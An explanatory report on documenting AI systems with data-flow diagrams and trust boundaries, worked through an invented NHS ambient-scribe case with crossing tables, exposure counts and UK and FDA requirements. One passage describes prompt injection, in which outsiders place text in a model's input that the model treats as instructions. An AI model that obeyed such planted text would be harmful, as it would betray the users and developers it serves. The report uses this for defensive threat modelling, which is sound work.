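# Data-flow diagrams with trust boundaries in the safety assurance of AI systems

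## What the diagrams show and what they can prove

A data-flow diagram shows where information enters a system, what handles it, where the system stores it and where it leaves. Software analysts have drawn such diagrams since the 1970s. Security engineers later added dotted lines, called trust boundaries, where information passes from one party's control to another's. Builders of AI systems now use these diagrams to document their products, and a buyer or regulator can use them to see which companies receive, say, the text of a medical consultation. This makes the diagrams a tool of assurance, which means giving reviewable evidence that a claim about a system's safety or security holds. The diagrams are fairly loose, though, so a reader needs to know what the author is claiming with each mark.

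### Elements and symbols

The notation has four elements. An external entity is a person or system outside the builders' control, such as a customer or another firm's website. A process does something to data; in software it is usually running code. A data store holds data at rest, in a file or a database. A data flow is a labeled arrow that shows which data moves from one element to another.

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) draws an external entity as a rectangle, a process as a circle, a data store as a pair of parallel lines and a data flow as an arrow. Other authors draw a process as a rounded rectangle and a store as an open-ended one. No official standard sets the shapes, and O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems*, a book chapter on threat modelling, describes its own as "conventions, not rules". A diagram used as evidence therefore needs a key to explain its shapes.

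IBM's *What is a data flow diagram (DFD)?* states that an external entity may not connect directly to a data store, so a process must stand between them. That process is the natural place to check data from outside. The notation has no symbol for a decision, a loop or a moment in time, which Easterbrook (2001) lists among its disadvantages in the lecture *Structured Modeling Methods*. An arrow shows that data can travel along a path, but not whether it does so on every request or once a year.

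### Context, logical and physical diagrams

A context diagram shows the whole system as one process, along with the people and outside systems that exchange data with it. A logical diagram breaks that process into steps and shows what happens to the data in each, regardless of which machines or suppliers do the work. A physical diagram shows the system as built, including its servers, suppliers, regions, protocols, logs and copies of the data.

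Open Textbooks' *Reading Data Flow Diagrams* (2016) illustrates the difference between physical and logical diagrams with a shop's cash receipts. In the physical diagram, a sales clerk takes cash from the customer and hands it, with a register tape, to the cashier. This shows who holds the money but very little about what the clerk does with it. In the logical diagram, verbs name the processes of receiving the payment, recording it, verifying it and depositing it in the bank. The diagram doesn't specify who or what does these things, whether the payment was cash or a card, or whether the record is a book or a computer file.

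Many texts also number their diagrams by level of detail, with each level breaking down the processes of the level above. IBM and Easterbrook both call the context diagram level 0 and its first breakdown level 1. Open Textbooks calls that first breakdown level 0, because its processes are numbered 1.0, 2.0 and so on. A supplier's "level 0 diagram" may therefore be either drawing. Any level below the context diagram can have a logical or a physical diagram, so the number doesn't indicate which kind it is. It is safer to ask for the diagrams by name.

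A reviewer can usefully check whether diagrams at two levels balance, meaning that the same flows enter and leave a process on the upper diagram and the lower one that expands it. If the detailed diagram has an arrow to an analytics company and the context diagram doesn't show that company, one of them is wrong, and a reviewer can find this without knowing the software.

In AI systems, unexpected data flows tend to appear on the physical diagram rather than the logical one. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) follows a single prompt (the text given to a language model as its input) through the software that runs such models on a home computer. A logical diagram shows one step, in which the model answers the user's prompt. On the machine, the application may copy the prompt while parsing it, rewrite it to fit a template, hold it in memory, write it to storage and expose it through a programming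 interface. Different components control the prompt at different points, so a guarantee of confidentiality at one point is little evidence of confidentiality at the others.

### From structured analysis to STRIDE

Data-flow diagrams come from structured analysis, a method for working out what an organisation's software should do by following its data. IBM credits the software engineers Larry Constantine and Ed Yourdon with introducing the diagrams, and Tom DeMarco, Chris Gane and Trish Sarson with making them popular. DeMarco wanted analysts to draw four complete models in order: a physical model of the existing system, a logical model of it, a logical model of the new system, and a physical model of that.

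Bansler and Bødker (1993), in *A Reappraisal of Structured Analysis*, interviewed nine designers in three Danish data-processing departments and found that they used the diagrams but ignored the prescribed procedure. Two of their criticisms still matter when the diagrams are used as evidence. First, structured analysis has no way to specify who has authority over a step or responsibility for it. Second, DeMarco told analysts to concentrate on regular, main-line processing and leave error handling aside, although error handling is a common way for data to end up somewhere unexpected.

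The security use grew up separately at Microsoft. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed a checklist of six kinds of threat under the acronym STRIDE:

- spoofing, or passing for another user or system;
- tampering, or changing data without permission;
- repudiation, or denying an act when nobody can prove otherwise;
- information disclosure;
- denial of service;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining more rights than the system should grant.

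Their memo gave examples of each of the six threats and noted which kinds of product were susceptible, but it contained no data-flow diagrams. Microsoft later combined the six threats with the diagrams. In the method Shostack describes, engineers draw the system, check each element for the threats that usually affect its type, choose a remedy for each threat, and then validate the result. Tampering, for example, affects processes, data stores and data flows, while spoofing affects processes and external entities. A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements. Shostack says data-flow diagrams were chosen because engineers understood them easily and many attacks involve the movement of data.

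The checklist reflects the priorities of its first users. Shostack does not claim that it applies everywhere and says it concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. He mentions "information disclosure by external entity" as an extension another organisation might want, and this may well be the main concern for a firm that sends its customers' words to an outside AI supplier. The University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter, points to another gap. STRIDE has no category for physical harm, such as injury to a patient from a configuration error in a medical device.

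### Why a boundary needs a label

Microsoft added trust boundaries to the 1970s notation. Shostack defined them in 2008 as places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels, but *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) found three meanings in use for the same dashed line. It may mark different levels of trust or privilege, an assumption about attackers (for example, that none of them can get inside), or a fact about deployment (such as which machines share a local network).

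In one example, a hospital system synchronises health records with a cloud service. The boxes around the hospital and the cloud show where things run, while a smaller box inside the cloud marks a different privilege level. The cloud's boundary can also mean that the attacker is outside it, which may not be true of the hospital's boundary. All these lines look alike, and an engineer who misreads one may put an access check where it doesn't help.

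Adam Shostack replied in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog with a fourth meaning, in which a boundary separates principals (parties that act with their own rights) by means of some control, and the control creates the boundary. This meaning is the most useful for assurance because a reviewer can ask to see the control, and without one the line marks only a hoped-for boundary. In a later post, *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, he drops the word "trust", which had confused some learners, and says that "boundary" informally covers a location, the policy that applies there and the technical system that enforces the policy.

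In what follows, a trust zone is a part of the system under one party's control and one set of access rules, and a trust boundary is the labelled line between two zones. A good label names the party in control on each side, what changes at the line, and what enforces the change. *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* on the Shostack + Friends Blog defines a boundary as a closed shape, usually a box, because an arc across the page leaves readers unsure whether a given process is inside it.

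### Drawing an AI model

In a data-flow diagram, a running language model is a process. Its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, are a data store that the process reads. The prompt and output are data flows into and out of the process. The trust zones these elements belong in depend on how an organisation obtains its model. *Strategy for threat modeling AI* on the Shostack + Friends Blog distinguishes three ways: training a model, operating one that somebody else trained, and calling one over the network through a supplier's interface. In the last case, the model and its weights are in the supplier's zone, and the customer relies largely on the supplier's description to draw them.

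Most applications build the prompt from several sources. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, lists the developer's standing instructions, the user's input, retrieved documents, stored memory and the outputs of tools. A tool is an outside function that the model's output can trigger, such as a web search or a program that sends e-mail. A diagram should show a separate arrow from each source into a process with a name such as "assemble prompt", and one arrow from that process to the model.

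That last arrow can conceal prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input, perhaps through a web page or an attached file, and the model treats it as an instruction. Zhou and colleagues draw five trust boundaries for hosted models, one of which runs inside the prompt and separates the developer's instructions, the user's words and third-party content. They find that current models have no point at which to enforce this boundary, because all three arrive as tokens (the units of text a model reads) in a single sequence. Sion and colleagues described the general weakness in 2020. A data-flow diagram does not distinguish data that a system treats as data from data that it treats as code. The diagram shows the outsider's text crossing a trust boundary as it enters the process that assembles the prompt, but from there the text travels inside an arrow that appears to come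 from the developer.

Practitioners disagree about whether AI calls for new symbols. Shostack, in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to language models, draws a system that runs downloaded weights and holds that ordinary diagrams need no extension for it. Some newer methods add symbols for prompts and pre-trained models. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real business system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes (3 of them using language models), 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities. The ordinary four elements cover the whole system, including the flow that brings e-mail attachments to a model. This supports Shostack's view that such systems can be drawn without new symbols, but the arrow for that flow does not show that an attachment could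 contain instructions to the model.

### Crossings and exposure

With every element inside exactly one zone, a crossing has a simple definition. Let zone(x) be the trust zone that contains element x; where boxes are nested, take the innermost. A data flow from s to t crosses a boundary when

zone(s) ≠ zone(t).

The test depends only on the two ends of the arrow, not on how neatly the dotted line is drawn. Microsoft's training page *Trust boundary* similarly describes boundaries by the change of trust zone along a flow.

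Data exposure is the set of zones that a class of data, or anything derived from it, can reach. To find it, an analyst starts a list of elements with the one where the data enters, then adds the target of every flow that carries the data, or something derived from it, out of an element already on the list. The analyst repeats this step until it adds no new elements, then lists the zones that contain them.

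In an invented example, an employee types a question into the company's web application, which keeps a log and sends the question to a supplier's model. The supplier stores recent prompts. The model's answer returns to the application and then to the employee. When a request fails, the application sends a copy to an outside error-tracking firm. Five of the seven flows cross a trust boundary, while the writes to the company's log and the supplier's store stay within a zone. The question can reach four zones: the employee's laptop, the company, the supplier and the error-tracking firm. An analyst who drew only the normal processing would have missed the error-tracking firm.

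The result depends on where the analyst draws the trust boundaries. If the analyst counts the supplier as part of the company's zone because the two have a contract, the crossings fall from five to three, even though the system hasn't changed. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare assistant into eight zones, treats flows between zones as possible attack paths, and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure. Under that assumption, omitting a boundary leaves the flows across it unchecked. Omitting an intermediary causes a similar error. If a reseller relays the traffic to the model, one arrow on the logical diagram should be two crossings on the physical one, with one more zone exposed.

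The cautious rule for what counts as "derived" treats a model's output as though it contained everything in its input. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) presents a method for working out which parts of a prompt appear in the output, which could justify a narrower definition. Without such evidence, the cautious rule seems the right default.

### The crossing summary

Arrows cannot hold all this information. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, a paper with both Sion and Shostack among its authors, describe the dilemma: the limited meaning of the diagrams makes them hard to reason about, while enriching them endangers the simplicity that makes people use them. A table beside the drawing is a reasonable way out. A crossing summary has one row per crossing and these columns:

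| Column | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Data | The class of data and its sensitivity, under the same name everywhere in the table |
| From | The sending element, its zone and the party in charge |
| To | The receiving element, its zone and the party in charge |
| Control | What limits or protects the flow, and which end enforces it |
| Retention | How long the receiver keeps the data, including logs, replicas and backups |
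| Evidence | A pointer to the code, setting or contract that proves the entry |

Several of these come from the details that O'Reilly advises modellers to record for flows and stores: protocol, type and sensitivity of data, protection, replication and backup. The same chapter advises against writing access controls on the flow, since the server or client at the end of the arrow provides them. Consistent names for data address a problem noted by Sion and colleagues, that two flows with different labels may carry the same data without the diagram showing it.

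### Claims the diagram can and cannot support

The diagrams can support claims about where data can go, such as "customer e-mails never reach the analytics supplier", and about who is answerable at each trust-boundary crossing. Claims about who is answerable also require the table because, as Bansler and Bødker observed, the original method has no way to express responsibility.

A claim that data never reaches some zone is the harder of the two to support, because a single arrow into that zone refutes it and the diagram supports it only if no arrow is missing. As Shostack puts it, "the model is not the code". Microsoft dealt with this partly by requiring named individuals to sign off that a diagram showed all the trust boundaries and accurately represented the product under construction. With a signature, a reviewer knows whom to ask. A traceability link, the pointer in the evidence column,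 is stronger because the reviewer can open the setting or contract and check it. When the other party is an AI supplier, even the link may lead only to a promise. Zhou and colleagues note that a customer hands over data and receives in return claims about which model ran and how much text it processed.

The diagram cannot show whether the model's answers are right. A model that gives the correct dose of a drug and a model that invents one have the same process, arrows and store of weights. Evidence about whether the answers are right has to come from tests of the model's outputs.

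## A clinic's AI note-taker drawn at three levels

The following example is invented. A doctors' practice in England buys software that records consultations and drafts the notes, a type of product that the National Health Service (NHS) calls an ambient scribe. The practice uses it for 30 consultations a day. Four organisations handle the data, and each is a trust zone of its own:

- Zone A is the practice, with the clinician's tablet and the patient record.
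- Zone B is the supplier's cloud, with the transcription software and a store of transcripts.
- Zone C is the company that runs the language model.
- Zone D is a vendor that collects error reports for the supplier's engineers.

The clinician starts a recording on the tablet, which sends the audio to the supplier (F1). The patient record system sends a list of the patient's current medicines and allergies (F8), which helps the transcription software recognise drug names. The software writes a transcript, saves it in the transcript store (F2) and sends it to the language model (F3). The model returns a draft note (F4). The supplier's layout software puts the draft into the practice's template and sends it to the tablet (F5). The clinician corrects and approves it, and the tablet files the approved note in the patient record (F6).

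The transcription software also sends the error-monitoring vendor a log entry about every consultation, with a few lines of the transcript attached (F7). The supplier's engineers switched on this detailed logging before launch to help find faults, and nobody switched it off.

| Flow | Data | Zones | Crossing? | Highest-level diagram that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Consultation audio | A to B | Yes | Context |
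| F2 | Transcript, to the store | Within B | No | Logical |
| F3 | Transcript, to the model | B to C | Yes | Logical |
| F4 | Draft note, from the model | C to B | Yes | Logical |
| F5 | Draft note, to the tablet | B to A | Yes | Context |
| F6 | Approved note, to the record | Within A | No | Logical |
| F7 | Logs with transcript excerpts | B to D | Yes | Physical |
| F8 | Extract of the patient's record | A to B | Yes | Context |

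Six of the eight flows are crossings. The context diagram shows three of them, the logical diagram five and the physical diagram all six.

### The context diagram

The context diagram has one circle, labelled "AI note-taker", and two rectangles, labelled "clinician's tablet" and "patient record". A box marked "practice" encloses the rectangles, and a box marked "supplier" encloses the circle. Arrows for the audio and the record extract run into the circle, and an arrow for the draft note runs out. F6 doesn't appear, because it runs between two things outside the system.

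This drawing is detailed enough for a patient leaflet. It shows that the patient's voice and part of their record leave the practice, and that a draft comes back. It is accurate, but the circle contains three companies, because the analyst has defined the system as the service the practice buys, which includes the model provider and the error-monitoring vendor.

Checking that the levels balance doesn't reveal the problem, because the same three flows enter and leave the service on every lower diagram. An analyst who defined the system as the supplier's own software would have to draw C and D as rectangles outside the circle, and the context diagram would show all six crossings. The notation allows both drawings, so a practice that receives a context diagram should ask which organisations are inside the circle.

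### The logical diagram

The logical diagram replaces the circle with five processes (record the consultation, transcribe it, draft the note, lay out the draft, check and approve it) and two data stores (the transcripts and the patient record). It doesn't name who carries out each process, so the analyst draws the trust boundaries over it afterwards. F3 and F4 then show up as boundary crossings, because the drafting happens at C.

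This is the best of the three diagrams for asking whether each step needs the data it receives. The model needs the patient's words but probably not the patient's name, so the supplier could replace names with codes before F3. Heidi Health's *Data Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) describes a real scribe that works this way. Software replaces details such as names, addresses and phone numbers with artificial identifiers before the transcript goes to the step that writes the notes.

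The logical diagram correctly omits F7, because reporting errors to an outside vendor isn't a step in writing a clinical note.

### The physical diagram

The physical diagram shows the tablet, the patient record server, the supplier's application server and transcript database, the model provider's API and the vendor's log store. It labels each box with the company in charge and the country. Zones B and C run in the UK, while the log store at D is in the United States. The diagram marks each crossing as an encrypted connection.

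F7 appears here as an arrow from the application server to the log store. Encryption protects the excerpts from someone who taps the connection, but the vendor has to decrypt them to show them to the supplier's engineers. F7 exists because of a logging setting, and only somebody with access to the supplier's configuration can confirm it. An analyst could not have found it by watching the clinician work or reading the product's description.

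The country label matters too. X-on's *Surgery Assist V5 Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) covers a web assistant that directs patients to a practice's administrative services. In the section on data flows, X-on answers no to a question about international sharing because all storage and processing servers are in the UK. The invented practice would wrongly give the same answer if it relied on its logical diagram.

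The number of crossings also depends on who hosts the patient record. If another company does, that company is a fifth zone, F6 becomes a crossing and the total rises to seven.

### The crossing summary

The summary has one row for each of the six crossings.

| Crossing | Data | From | To | Control | Retention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Consultation audio: health data, voices of patient and clinician | Tablet, zone A, the practice | Transcription software, zone B, the supplier | Encrypted connection; B accepts only tablets on the practice's account | Audio until the transcript is complete; transcript in B's store for 10 working days | Contract; deletion settings at B |
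| F3 | Transcript: health data, names | Transcription software, zone B, the supplier | Language model, zone C, the model provider | Encrypted connection; supplier's access key; ban on training with the text | None after the reply, according to C | C's terms of service |
| F4 | Draft note: health data, names | Language model, zone C, the model provider | Layout software, zone B, the supplier | Same connection as F3 | Until the clinician approves the note | Deletion settings at B |
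| F5 | Draft note: health data, names | Layout software, zone B, the supplier | Tablet, zone A, the practice | Clinician's login; approval before filing | Until the clinician approves the note | Tablet settings |
| F7 | Log entries with transcript excerpts: health data, sometimes names | Transcription software, zone B, the supplier | Log store, zone D, the error-monitoring vendor | Encrypted connection; no limit on content | 20 working days | Retention setting at D; no contract term |
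| F8 | Record extract: medicines, allergies | Patient record, zone A, the practice | Transcription software, zone B, the supplier | Read-only access to the open record | Until the transcript is complete | Interface agreement between the practice and B |

The practice can check much of F1, F5 and F8 itself, because one end of each flow is on its own equipment. It depends on the supplier for the other three rows. F3 has the weakest evidence of the rows that look complete, because its retention entry rests on C's own statement and neither the practice nor the supplier can look inside C to check it.

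F2 has no row because it stays within B. The transcript store appears in the table only because the analyst recorded it under retention in F1, so the retention column has to cover the data and everything the receiver makes from it.

### Data exposure

The analyst works out the data exposure of each class of data by following the arrows. For the transcript, the list starts with the transcription software. F2 adds the transcript store, F3 adds the language model and F7 adds the vendor's log store. The model's draft derives from the transcript, so F4 adds the layout software, F5 adds the tablet and F6 adds the patient record. F8 leads from the record back to the transcription software, which is already on the list, so the search stops. The list has elements in all four zones.

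The same search gives a smaller answer on the less detailed diagrams, as the three right-hand columns show.

| Data class | Zones that hold it unaltered | With derived data: context diagram | With derived data: logical diagram | With derived data: physical diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | A, B | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Record extract | A, B | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Transcript | B, C, D | Not shown | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
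| Draft note | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Approved note | A | Not shown | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

Transcript text reaches D word for word, and only the physical diagram shows it.

The bottom row is correct even though the approved note goes only from the tablet to the patient record, because the search ignores time and treats this visit and the next as parts of the same path. If the clinician prescribes a new medicine and records it, F8 sends the updated list of medicines to B at the patient's next visit. The transcription software uses that list, and the drug's name may turn up in a transcript and then in an excerpt at D.

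The cautious rule for derived data gives the same answer for all five classes in this system, so it cannot rank the risks, though it is still the right rule for testing a claim that data never reaches D. The column for unaltered data is more useful for ranking. A practice could also justify a narrower claim with evidence. For example, if the interface agreement for F8 permits only coded entries for medicines and allergies, the practice can reasonably claim that the free text of its approved notes stays in zone A, but not that all information from those notes stays there.

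### How much data is at D

Zones show where data can go but not how much of it is there. For F7 the amount at any time is the daily number of consultations, times the number of excerpts from each, times the number of working days that the vendor keeps them:

30 × 1 × 20 = 600 excerpts.

The total reaches 600 on the twentieth working day and stays there, because 30 old entries drop out each day and 30 new ones arrive. An excerpt is only a few lines of a consultation, but it can contain a name and a diagnosis.

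The supplier keeps full transcripts for only 10 working days, so B holds 300 at a time. Half of the 600 excerpts at D therefore come from consultations whose transcripts the supplier has already deleted. A practice that asked only about the transcript store would get an accurate answer but would not learn that the supplier keeps excerpts for longer.

A thief could copy all 600 stored excerpts in a single visit. Someone who kept reading with a stolen password for 60 working days would see those 600 and another 1,800 as they arrived, 2,400 in all. The vendor's store may also pool the logs of the supplier's other customers. If it does, and 200 practices of the same size use the product, D holds 120,000 excerpts, although each practice would calculate only 600 from its own diagram.

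Tandem Health, a real supplier, reports a similar period for identifiable text. Its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) describes an algorithm that removes names, addresses and other identifiers from transcripts and notes after 30 days. At 30 consultations per working day, 30 calendar days would leave 600 to 660 transcripts still containing identifiers.

### Turning the table into decisions

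The F7 row is the obvious place to start, because the copy at D does not benefit the patient or the clinician. The practice and the supplier can change it in several ways.

| Decision | Zones that transcript text or derived data can reach | Excerpts at D | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A, B, C, D | 600 | |
| Keep log entries for 5 working days | A, B, C, D | 150 | Engineers have a week to look into a fault |
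| Log only failures, at an assumed 2% of consultations | A, B, C, D | 12 | Bad transcripts that the software counts as successes go unseen |
| Redact names at B before sending | A, B, C, D | 600, redacted | Redaction software misses some names, and other details can identify a patient |
| Put D under written terms | A, B, C, D | 600 | A thief could still read the same text |
| Send only an error code and a consultation number | A, B, C | 0 | Engineers must look up the transcript at B within 10 working days |

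The last option is the only one that keeps the transcript from D. It seems the best choice here, since the engineers can still find the transcript at B as long as the supplier keeps it. D still learns that a consultation took place, and when.

If the supplier's engineers do need the text, redaction has to happen before the data crosses the boundary, because software at D that hides names on the screen would leave them in the vendor's store. A written description can leave this order unclear. X-on's assessment says the assistant sends a patient's question to an OpenAI model and that personal data is removed "at this point", which could mean before or after the question leaves the assistant. Even with names redacted, a rare diagnosis, the name of a small practice and the time of an appointment may identify a patient.

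A contract determines who must answer for D's conduct and gives the practice an entry for the evidence column, but it doesn't change the arrows or the number of excerpts. Surrey Heartlands ICB, an NHS body that plans local health services, relied on this kind of measure in an advice note to practices about a real scribe made by Accurx. It judged that the remaining risks would fall within its "low" band if the practice signed a data processor deed and had a contract that named the specific services, ran for a fixed period and did not contradict the deed. These steps are sensible, but they don't reduce the amount of data a thief could find.

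The other rows lead to smaller decisions. The supplier can replace names with codes before F3, as Heidi Health does. The practice can limit F8 to medicines and allergies and refuse a later request for the full record unless the supplier explains why transcription needs it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests much the same measures in *How do we do a DPIA?*, including not collecting certain types of data, shortening retention, anonymising or pseudonymising data, and having clear data-sharing agreements. The ICO asks organisations to record whether each measure would reduce or eliminate the risk it addresses. In the invented case, shorter retention would reduce the risk at D, and sending only error codes would eliminate the risk that D leaks transcript text.

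### What UK rules ask for on data flows

A practice in England would record these decisions in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which describes a planned use of personal data, assesses the risks to people and lists measures to reduce them. The practice would be the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The supplier would be a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

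According to NHS England's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA*, the law very probably requires a data protection impact assessment for a scribe. Scribes usually process health data on a large scale and automatically evaluate personal aspects of people, and the public does not yet understand the technology well. Medical-device law is less likely to apply. MHRA (2026), Great Britain's medical-device regulator, confirmed in July that products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review fall outside device regulation.

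In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the ICO expects a systematic description of the processing, "including data flows". In its audit guidance, *Risks and data protection impact assessments*, it asks more specifically that assessments set out the relationships and flows between controllers, processors, people and systems. Neither page requires a diagram. The University of Roehampton's assessment form suggests a flow diagram but accepts other kinds of description.

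Some health bodies go further. NHS England (2025) made "Data Flow Diagram" the second numbered section of one of its assessments. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* requires a diagram from anyone who applies for the agency's protected data. The diagram must have a key and show every person, organisation and system involved, the system boundaries, the flows, processes and stores, and any international transfers. Applicants should start with a context diagram and break it down as needed. The invented practice's context diagram would not meet this standard by itself, because it doesn't show C and D. The standard doesn't apply to a practice buying a scribe, but it is a good model for what to ask of a supplier.

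The ICO also suggests, as good practice rather than a legal duty, that an organisation keep two versions of its assessment. One gives a full technical description, and the other explains at a higher level how the personal data leads to the outputs. The physical diagram and crossing summary would suit the technical version, and the context diagram would suit the higher-level one, provided it names every organisation in the circle.

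One of NHS England's two documents on scribes, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health*, is for the people who choose and install the products. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, dates the guidance's current third version to 29 July 2026. The guidance lists questions for buyers, including where the supplier accesses, shares and stores data, and how long it keeps each type, such as audio, transcripts, user interactions and final outputs. These correspond closely to the "to" and "retention" columns of a crossing summary. NHS England also wants the assessment to cover "invisible processing", meaning uses of data that the people concerned don't know about, and F7 is a clear example.

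The other document, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, is for information-governance staff, who oversee how an organisation handles data. It contains several rules that bear directly on the example:

- Organisations should check where the supplier or the practice stores inputs and outputs "at each stage". A practice that checked only the tablet, the transcript store and the patient record would miss D.
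- Once a record is in its final place, organisations should delete the copies held elsewhere during processing. The 600 excerpts at D break this rule every day.
- Patients have a right to copies of the audio, transcripts and notes held about them, and the practice must pause deletion when somebody asks. If D holds excerpts, the practice has to be able to find them there and stop the 20-day deletion.
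- The practice must document who is controller and who is processor for each processing activity. A supplier that decides for itself on some of the purposes and means may be a joint controller. The supplier's decision to send excerpts to D raises that question.

NHS England accepts that a practice may need to keep a recording and transcript for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. That exception might justify longer retention in the transcript store at B, where somebody can compare transcripts with notes, but it would be hard to apply to fragments in an error log.

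### Who fills in the flows

A practice has the legal duty to complete the assessment, but the supplier knows where the data goes. Accurx fills in key parts of its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* for its scribe, and explains that, as a processor, it cannot complete the assessment for the practice. The ICO allows controllers to reproduce a processor's material, such as a flow diagram from a manual, though it advises against copying large sections. This is reasonable, but a practice that copies a supplier's logical diagram will also leave out whatever the supplier left out.

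Heidi Health's assessment has a flow diagram and a table of four flows. In the first flow, clinicians obtain consent and the software transcribes the consultation. In the next three, models remove identifying details, the de-identified transcript becomes notes, and clinicians may use the notes to update records or write referrals. The table gives each flow a description and a type, which is "Collection" for the first and "Use" for the rest. It has no column for the recipient, so a reader can follow what happens to the data but cannot tell from the table which company carries out each step.

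A retention column would also have helped clarify a point elsewhere in the document. Heidi Health mentions a cloud hosting provider that stores transcripts and notes, then states that it enforces zero retention with all third-party service providers once they have completed the necessary tasks. Both can be true if storage counts as an ongoing task. A row giving the hosting provider's retention period would settle this.

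NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026, including Accurx, Heidi Health, Tandem and X-on. Suppliers certify themselves and NHS organisations can view their evidence, but the local organisation remains responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A practice can use the registry to look for a supplier's documents, but it still has to check for itself whether a flow such as F7 is missing from them.

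### Choosing controls with SAFE-AI

Once the analyst has found the crossings, somebody has to choose the controls for them. UK guidance names a few, such as encryption and access controls, but does not match them to the parts of an AI system. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, tries to do this for US government systems. It uses the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a long list of numbered security measures that federal agencies already follow, and identifies 100 of those controls as potentially affected by AI.

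The framework divides an AI system into four elements: the environment, the AI platform, the AI model and the AI data. A table lists threats in rows and the four elements in columns, with the relevant control numbers in each cell. Each row also describes the concern and the risk that remains after the controls are in place. The row for "sensitive information disclosure" fits the note-taker best.

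| Element | What it covers | In the invented example | Controls against disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infrastructure, network, computing and storage | Servers, transcript store and network connections | AC-04, AC-04-25, AC-06, AC-21, AC-24, PL-08, PM-07, PM-18 |
| AI platform | Application software, AI software and operating system | Transcription and layout software, including the logging | AC-04, AC-04-25, AC-06, AC-21, AC-23, AC-24, AU-06, SC-28, SI-07 |
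| AI model | The program that turns input into output | The language model at C and the speech model at B | AC-04, AC-04-25, AC-06, SC-04, SC-08, SC-28, SI-07, SI-20 |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning models | None, unless somebody trains on the transcripts | AC-04, AC-04-25, AC-06, AC-21, SC-04, SC-08, SC-28, SI-07, SI-20 |

Three controls appear in every cell of the right-hand column. AC-04 requires a system to enforce rules about which information may flow where. AC-04-25 extends it to cover cleaning data before it moves between security domains, which here is the decision to redact at B. AC-06 is least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access they need. The environment row also includes PL-08, which calls for a description of the system's security and privacy architecture. A physical diagram with its trust boundaries would naturally be part of that description.

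The row covers logs less well. Its only logging control is AU-06, which is about reviewing logs. AU-03, which governs what logs contain, is listed against the loss and exposure of models but not against the disclosure of sensitive information. An analyst who worked only from this row might never ask what the supplier writes to its logs, and would have to reach F7 through AC-04 instead.

The definition of AI data covers data for training and tuning, so a transcript counts if the supplier or the model provider trains on it, but not if it only passes through a model as a prompt. Kressel and colleagues argue that a locally run model which does not change when it processes sensitive information cannot leak that information as a direct result. If the model does change, its owner must assume that it now contains the information and protect the model accordingly. On a data-flow diagram, training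 on transcripts would add an arrow from the transcript store to the model's weights, and data exposure would then extend to every zone that uses the model. This matters in practice because Heidi Health states that it uses aggregated de-identified information from consultations to improve its models.

When an outside company runs the AI service, Kressel and colleagues classify most of the controls as hybrid: the customer carries out part of each one and relies on the provider for the rest. The customer and provider must determine exactly who is responsible for which part. For F3, the invented supplier controls what it sends and keeps its access key safe, while C controls deletion after the reply. The control column of the crossing summary can record this split, in which only C's part depends on terms of service.

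Kressel and colleagues concede that it can be difficult to find all the pathways through which sensitive information might escape from a complex AI system, and they recommend some continuous monitoring. One control they list, SI-20, which NIST calls tainting, tests for leaks directly by planting recognisable data in a system to find out whether it leaves. The practice could record a mock consultation with a made-up drug name and ask the supplier to search all its own and its vendors' systems for that name. If the name turned up at D, the practice would know about F7 even if nobody had drawn it. If the name didn't turn up, that would be evidence only about the systems the supplier searched and the settings in force that day.

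## Medical devices: the architecture views the US regulator asks for

The clinic in the last example had to accept whatever drawings its supplier gave it. In the United States, makers of many medical devices must send evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. The current advice on the security part of that evidence is FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February to replace a June 2025 version. In it, the FDA asks for four kinds of drawing, called security architecture views, which are meant to show the trust boundaries of a device and of everything it connects to.

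### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

The guidance is not binding. In FDA documents, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The binding requirements are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA considers a Bluetooth radio or a USB port enough to meet the second condition, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online.

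The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

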